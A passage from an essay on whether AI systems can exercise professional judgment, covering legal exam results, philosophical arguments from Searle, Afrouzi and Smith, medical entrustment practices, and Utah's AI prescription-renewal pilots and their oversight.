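The committee first thought the judgments looked legally sound, but changed its mind on closer reading. A hurried panel applying Volokh's test might have passed GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o, which had the correct analysis for comparison, did pass all three. Volokh's proposal would be safer if the panel had to check every citation and hear a lawyer argue against each opinion before voting, since a judge normally hears the other side before being persuaded.

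The exam is good evidence about these three models but weaker evidence about AI in general. Each model wrote only one judgment, and the committee knew that a machine had written it. The technical team admits that it gave the models many earlier rulings, which may have misled them because the exam depended mostly on statutes. None of the three was a leading model by the end of 2026. Karp and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models are "fundamentally incapable" of replacing a human judge, a much broader claim than three failed scripts can support.

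### Newer exams and expert rubrics

Early language models had similar results on legal exams outside Poland. Karp and colleagues recount that GPT-4 beat the average candidate on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, but that a later analysis with more cautious assumptions put its overall performance at around the middle of the human range. In Brazil, models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did badly at drafting a petition.

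Models have since become much better at writing legal answers. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 earned two A+ grades and one B+ on eight law school exams, with the rest in the A range. A year earlier, o3 had done about as well. o3's worst grade was in administrative law, because its training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a precedent that had required courts to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The blog treats the lack of improvement as a possible plateau, but it could equally reflect the grading scale, which stops at A+. In either case, law exams test how well students apply the law to a complete set of facts they are given.

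PRBench, which Scale AI released in November 2025, is closer to the questions that clients ask. It contains 1,100 law and finance tasks, which 182 professionals based on their own work, and graders mark each answer against about 18 expert-written criteria. Of the 20 models tested, the best scored 0.37 out of 1 on the harder legal tasks, so its answers left out much of what the experts wanted. As with EuroExec, the score does not show how far the models trail lawyers, because a practising lawyer who had not seen the criteria might also miss many of them.

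### Advising, negotiating and choosing a strategy

The legal tests give their best evidence on applying rules to stated facts, which GPT-5 did without error and the Polish entrants did badly. They give less evidence on recognising what matters in a case, because the facts have usually been selected already. Spamann and Klöhn's briefs also isolated the one legal issue for the judges. GPT-4o's deference to a weak precedent is a minor reason for concern about how models weigh evidence, and the sentencing study does not show whether the sentences were right. Whether a model can recognise a good reason to depart from a rule remains untested, although legal experiments have attracted the most attention on this point.

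Judges are also a small part of the profession. Most lawyers spend their time advising, drafting and bargaining, and almost none of these studies observed a model doing so with another person. The woman whose brother was late wanted advice on whether to send a notice, not a judgment. A good lawyer would begin by finding out what she wants, which may be the company or only for her brother to start taking her seriously. The lawyer might advise holding off on the notice and writing a friendly letter that reserves her rights, so that her silence does not count as tolerating the lateness a third time. A rubric could award points for mentioning that letter, but it could hardly show whether the model had understood why this client, in this family, should send it.

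Evaluators could test such advice with actors playing the client, as they could with the roofer's fear of a bleed. Half of the actors would want control of the company above all else, and half would want to be on speaking terms with their brother at Christmas. In a second stage, a practising lawyer would represent the brother, and the model would negotiate by letter over several weeks, having been told what its client would accept and what it must not disclose. Evaluators would score the model against the priorities the client had written down beforehand. The model would sometimes have to tell her to settle for less than a court might award, and sometimes refuse a request, for example if she asked it to backdate a complaint about the earlier accounts.

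## Understanding, commitment and responsibility

Suppose a model drew out the roofer's fear of a bleed, advised the sister well and refused to backdate her complaint. Some philosophers and lawyers would still deny that it had exercised judgment, because they think judgment requires something that no performance can establish. They disagree about whether this is understanding, commitment or responsibility.

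### Symbols and reasons

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes the book prescribes and passes them back. His replies convince the people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor his replies. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything, since it too only manipulates symbols by rules.

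A common reply is that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, book and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still know no Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this, but a hospital need not wait for them to settle it. If a lack of understanding leads to bad decisions, unfamiliar and altered cases should expose it, as the goat puzzle did. A lack of understanding that never affects a decision gives the roofer no reason to distrust the advice, though it may matter a great deal to the philosophy of mind.

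An argument about judges is harder to set aside, because it grants that machines may understand what they write and may never make a mistake. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) imagines two judges. A Martian knows where every particle in the universe is and can work out from physics what ink a human judge's printer would have put on the page. A Syntax Monster has studied the patterns in so many texts that it can predict, word for word, what the human judge would have written. Both order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, as the human judge would have. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only talk about particles, and the monster can only talk about which words tend to follow which. Afrouzi thinks Tom could walk away "with a chuckle".

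1. In any legal system worth having, judges must base their decisions on reasons that at least attempt to justify them.
2. AI systems base their decisions on correlations.
3. A correlation may predict what a good judge would decide, but it does not even attempt to justify the decision.
4. AI systems therefore cannot make valid legal decisions, even if their judgments match a good judge's word for word.

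The monster resembles Block's lookup table, but Block objected that the table had no intelligence, whereas Afrouzi objects that the monster decides on the wrong basis. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, since the economist also works from correlations.

Afrouzi rejects Volokh's view that a persuasive opinion is enough. In many hard cases nobody can say beforehand which outcome is right, so the outcome gets part of its authority from how the court reached it. An opinion that defends a result a machine has already chosen by correlation does not supply that part of the authority. A human judge could decide each case afresh and give real reasons, but then the court would not need the machine.

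The second premise is the weak point. Language models did learn from correlations in text, but that does not settle how they handle a case. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the pregnant woman's case, the model went from her blood pressure to preeclampsia, and from there to a symptom worth asking about. This can be described as correlation, much as a doctor's thinking can be described as neurons firing. Afrouzi objects that the comparison confuses two levels, because neurons correspond to a computer's circuits and the statistics correspond to the doctor's reasoning. The correction is fair, but it does not show that statistics is the highest level at which a model can be described. If a system changed its ruling when, and only when, a legally relevant fact changed, it would also be reasonable to say that it took the fact into account.

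Human judges may not satisfy the first premise either. In the war-crimes experiment, their written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, although it seems to have influenced their decisions. Afrouzi replies that if human judges lack a proper basis for their decisions, this discredits human courts but does not justify machine ones. That is true, but researchers then have to find out whether a given judge, human or machine, decides for the stated reasons.

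The argument is most convincing when applied to courts. Tom has to obey the ruling, so he can reasonably demand a process that he and others could defend in advance. But the roofer can ignore his doctor, and when he asks about his risk of a bleed, he mostly wants the number to be right.

### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, distinguished reckoning from judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation with representations, such as numbers, words or images, and computers are extremely good at it. Judgment is "a form of thinking that is reliable, just, and committed", a definition quoted in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026). Smith used "commitment" to mean, roughly, that someone exercising judgment cares about getting the world right and not only about handling a description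 of it correctly.

1. A person with judgment will give up a neat answer, or even the categories behind it, when the world does not fit.
2. Doing so requires caring whether one is right about the world.
3. Existing AI systems do not care about anything.
4. They can therefore reckon but not judge.

The fire officer thought he understood the house fire until the water had too little effect. He then abandoned his account of the fire instead of explaining away the evidence against it. The systems in *ClinEdge*, by contrast, trusted a mistaken file over the X-ray that contradicted it.

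Whether the second premise is plausible depends on what "caring" means. If it means a feeling, the premise is doubtful, because an auditor who is impatient to leave for a holiday may still open the extra box of invoices, since that is how she works. If caring means a steady tendency to check, to notice what doesn't fit and to correct one's own mistakes, the second premise is plausible, but the third then has to be tested by experiment. The *ClinEdge* failures count against the systems that made them, but they are little evidence about systems that do better.

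Ordinary tests score replies to questions, so they are still poor at measuring this tendency. Suppose a model advises the roofer to continue his anticoagulant. A week later, an evaluator gives the model forty routine documents to file and puts among them a kidney result that makes his dose unsafe. Nobody asks about the roofer. A committed doctor who noticed the result would call him, even if the call revealed that she should have checked his kidneys earlier. A model that raised the problem only when asked would have reckoned well but shown little commitment. Doctors overlook results too, so they should take the same test.

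Smith could reply that a system might pass all these tests and still not care. But this objection would give no reason to expect the system to act any differently from one that did care. Similarly, patients have no grounds for complaint if their doctor is bored but conscientious.

### Someone to answer for it

According to the argument from responsibility, professional judgment requires someone who can be held to account. A client can demand an explanation from a lawyer, a court can make her pay damages, and a regulator can end her career. An AI system has no money, licence or reputation of its own to lose, so on this argument it cannot exercise professional judgment, however good its answers are.

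One reply is that institutions can carry the responsibility. Patients already sue hospitals for staff mistakes, and a firm that has to pay for its software's errors has a reason to prevent them. Another reply is that holding an office differs from having the ability it calls for. A surgeon who loses his licence for fraudulent billing can still recognise appendicitis, and someone can be appointed as a judge without being competent to decide cases.

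The second reply seems decisive about ability, because a legislature could change a system's legal standing without changing any of its answers. But the official definitions tie professional judgment to duties, so in that sense a system acting alone cannot exercise it.

The first reply only partly succeeds. A company can pay damages, but it may be unable to explain a decision, because a model's stated reasons need not be the ones that produced its answer. The person who signs for the work may not be able to explain it either. Rousse and Scapini describe practitioners who must supervise work they could not do themselves and still answer for the results. They argue that this responsibility should stay with people, but worry that AI is removing the junior jobs in which people learn the judgment it requires. A hospital that relies on a doctor's signature should therefore check that the doctor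 could spot a bad recommendation.

### How young doctors earn trust

Hospitals have to decide when a young doctor may work alone, and they do it without a theory of judgment. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed making the decision one task at a time, and he called these tasks entrustable professional activities. A trainee first watches a task, then does it with a supervisor in the room, then with one who can come quickly, then without supervision, and finally supervises others. A resident may be ready to treat a leg clot on her own but still need a supervisor in the room when she puts in a chest drain.

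Supervisors judge a trainee by the cases they have watched her handle, conversations about what she would do if something changed, and reports from nurses and colleagues. They consider whether she is honest and asks for help in time, as well as her skill. A resident who admits that she forgot to check a potassium level may gain their trust by doing so.

Supervisors can decide task by task how much supervision a medical resident needs and withdraw it in stages, and this approach carries over well to AI. Copying even gives AI an advantage, because evidence from a thousand clinics can bear on every identical copy of a system, while a supervisor's experience with one resident shows little about the next. But the copies may still do worse where patients differ from those in the trial, and they will all repeat the same mistakes.

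Updates are a greater difficulty. A resident who could treat clots on Monday can almost certainly treat them on Tuesday, but a developer can replace a model overnight with another of the same name, when the hospital has tested only the old one. The hospital would have to keep using the version it had tested, or test each new version on a large set of secret cases before giving it the same privileges.

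Supervisors also rely on what they know about people in general. If AI systems are as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, evaluators have to test things that no supervisor would think to check.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has tried a form of entrustment with software. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI system to renew prescriptions written by a clinician. According to Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the programme began in January 2026 and covered 192 drugs. The system checks the patient's identity and prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. It cannot change a dose or renew controlled substances, and must refer complex cases to a physician.

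For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that they review 5% to 10% each month. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a later change under which each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can leave the first phase.

The agreement names the rate at which physicians agree with the system as a benchmark but sets no figure, while later agreements do. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's system for psychiatric drugs needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, so physicians may disagree with it at most four times. It then needs more than 99% on the next 1,000. Nolla Health's system goes beyond renewals by diagnosing mild acne and prescribing creams for it. At first, two physicians must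 approve every prescription. To move past this stage, the system needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and must never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, that requires it to block the request or hand the patient to a human.

The company's evidence before the launch came from comparing its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The second figure is surprisingly high given the first, so either many of the conditions called for the same treatment or the standard for a match was generous. Medical Economics (2026) reports that officials said this analysis helped them decide to proceed. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a physician who thinks the state should have demanded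 data on renewals first.

Some of those data now exist. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system would therefore have renewed a prescription against the reviewer's view in about six or seven of every hundred requests. According to slides from the State of Utah, however, reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

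If doctors agree with each other only about nine times in ten, a requirement of 98% agreement is odd. A system could meet it by handling only easy cases, or by having reviewers who approve whatever they see. Reviewers may be inclined to accept the machine's recommendation if they read it first, so they should make their own decision before seeing it. A second doctor should review the same cases so that the state knows how much agreement to expect.

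Agreement is also weak evidence about rare harms. If none of the first 250 renewals is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 safe renewals, it could still be as high as 0.24%. Monthly sampling may not find the remaining cases. If ten dangerous renewals occurred in a month, a random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

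### The roofer asks for a refill

The agreement's list of drugs includes apixaban, an anticoagulant for clots in the legs and lungs, so a man like the roofer could ask for a renewal. Six months after his clot, it is an open question whether he should keep taking the drug at all, so renewing the prescription means deciding that he should, even though it looks like carrying out a decision a doctor has already made.

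The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised this kind of problem when it asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board's chair told Perrone that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

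Human practice is not always better. The company's proposal notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison when it considers whether the system should need the patient's health record. A system that asks eight sensible sets of questions may well be safer than a doctor who approves the renewal without asking any. But the roofer's case depends on whether the system recognises that a request that looks routine is not. The state should therefore test the system with some requests that ought to go to a physician and count how many it refers.

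The office promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that an accountable practitioner is behind every order, because each prescription carries a physician's name. Under the agreement, however, the licensing authority will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or cover claims itself. Utah has therefore kept compensation but given up some of the professional discipline that would hold the named physician accountable.

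Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes episodic. Supervision of a resident also becomes episodic once the resident has earned trust, so the objection depends on whether the evidence is good enough. Perrone reported in July 2026 that physicians were still reviewing every order, but that the company expected to end this soon. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from earlier in the pilot, listed no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. In October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

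Perrone reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to formally license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules, as Utah does. The federal Food and Drug Administration said it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Utah's office insists that its agreements do not license anyone to practise medicine, but Bressman thinks the state has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human.

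A doctor's licence covers a whole profession because the doctor has done years of supervised work, and because a doctor who is good at most of medicine usually knows when to ask about the rest. An AI system's licence would be better justified if it covered one task and one version of the system, and lapsed when the developer changed the model.

### Ability and authority

Understanding and commitment matter to whether a system has judgment to the extent that they affect what it notices, how it responds to changed facts and whether it corrects itself. Whether anyone should give the system authority is a separate question, which depends partly on responsibility. Afrouzi discusses how machines reason, but the argument is mostly about responsibility because it would still apply to a machine that decided every case correctly.

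Authority and judgment need not go together. Utah could reasonably let a system with very little judgment renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets, provided that its work is limited to cases that require little judgment and it reliably refers the exceptions. A country could also reasonably refuse to appoint a machine to its highest court, even if it judged better than any of the court's judges, because the people who must obey the court have a say in who decides.
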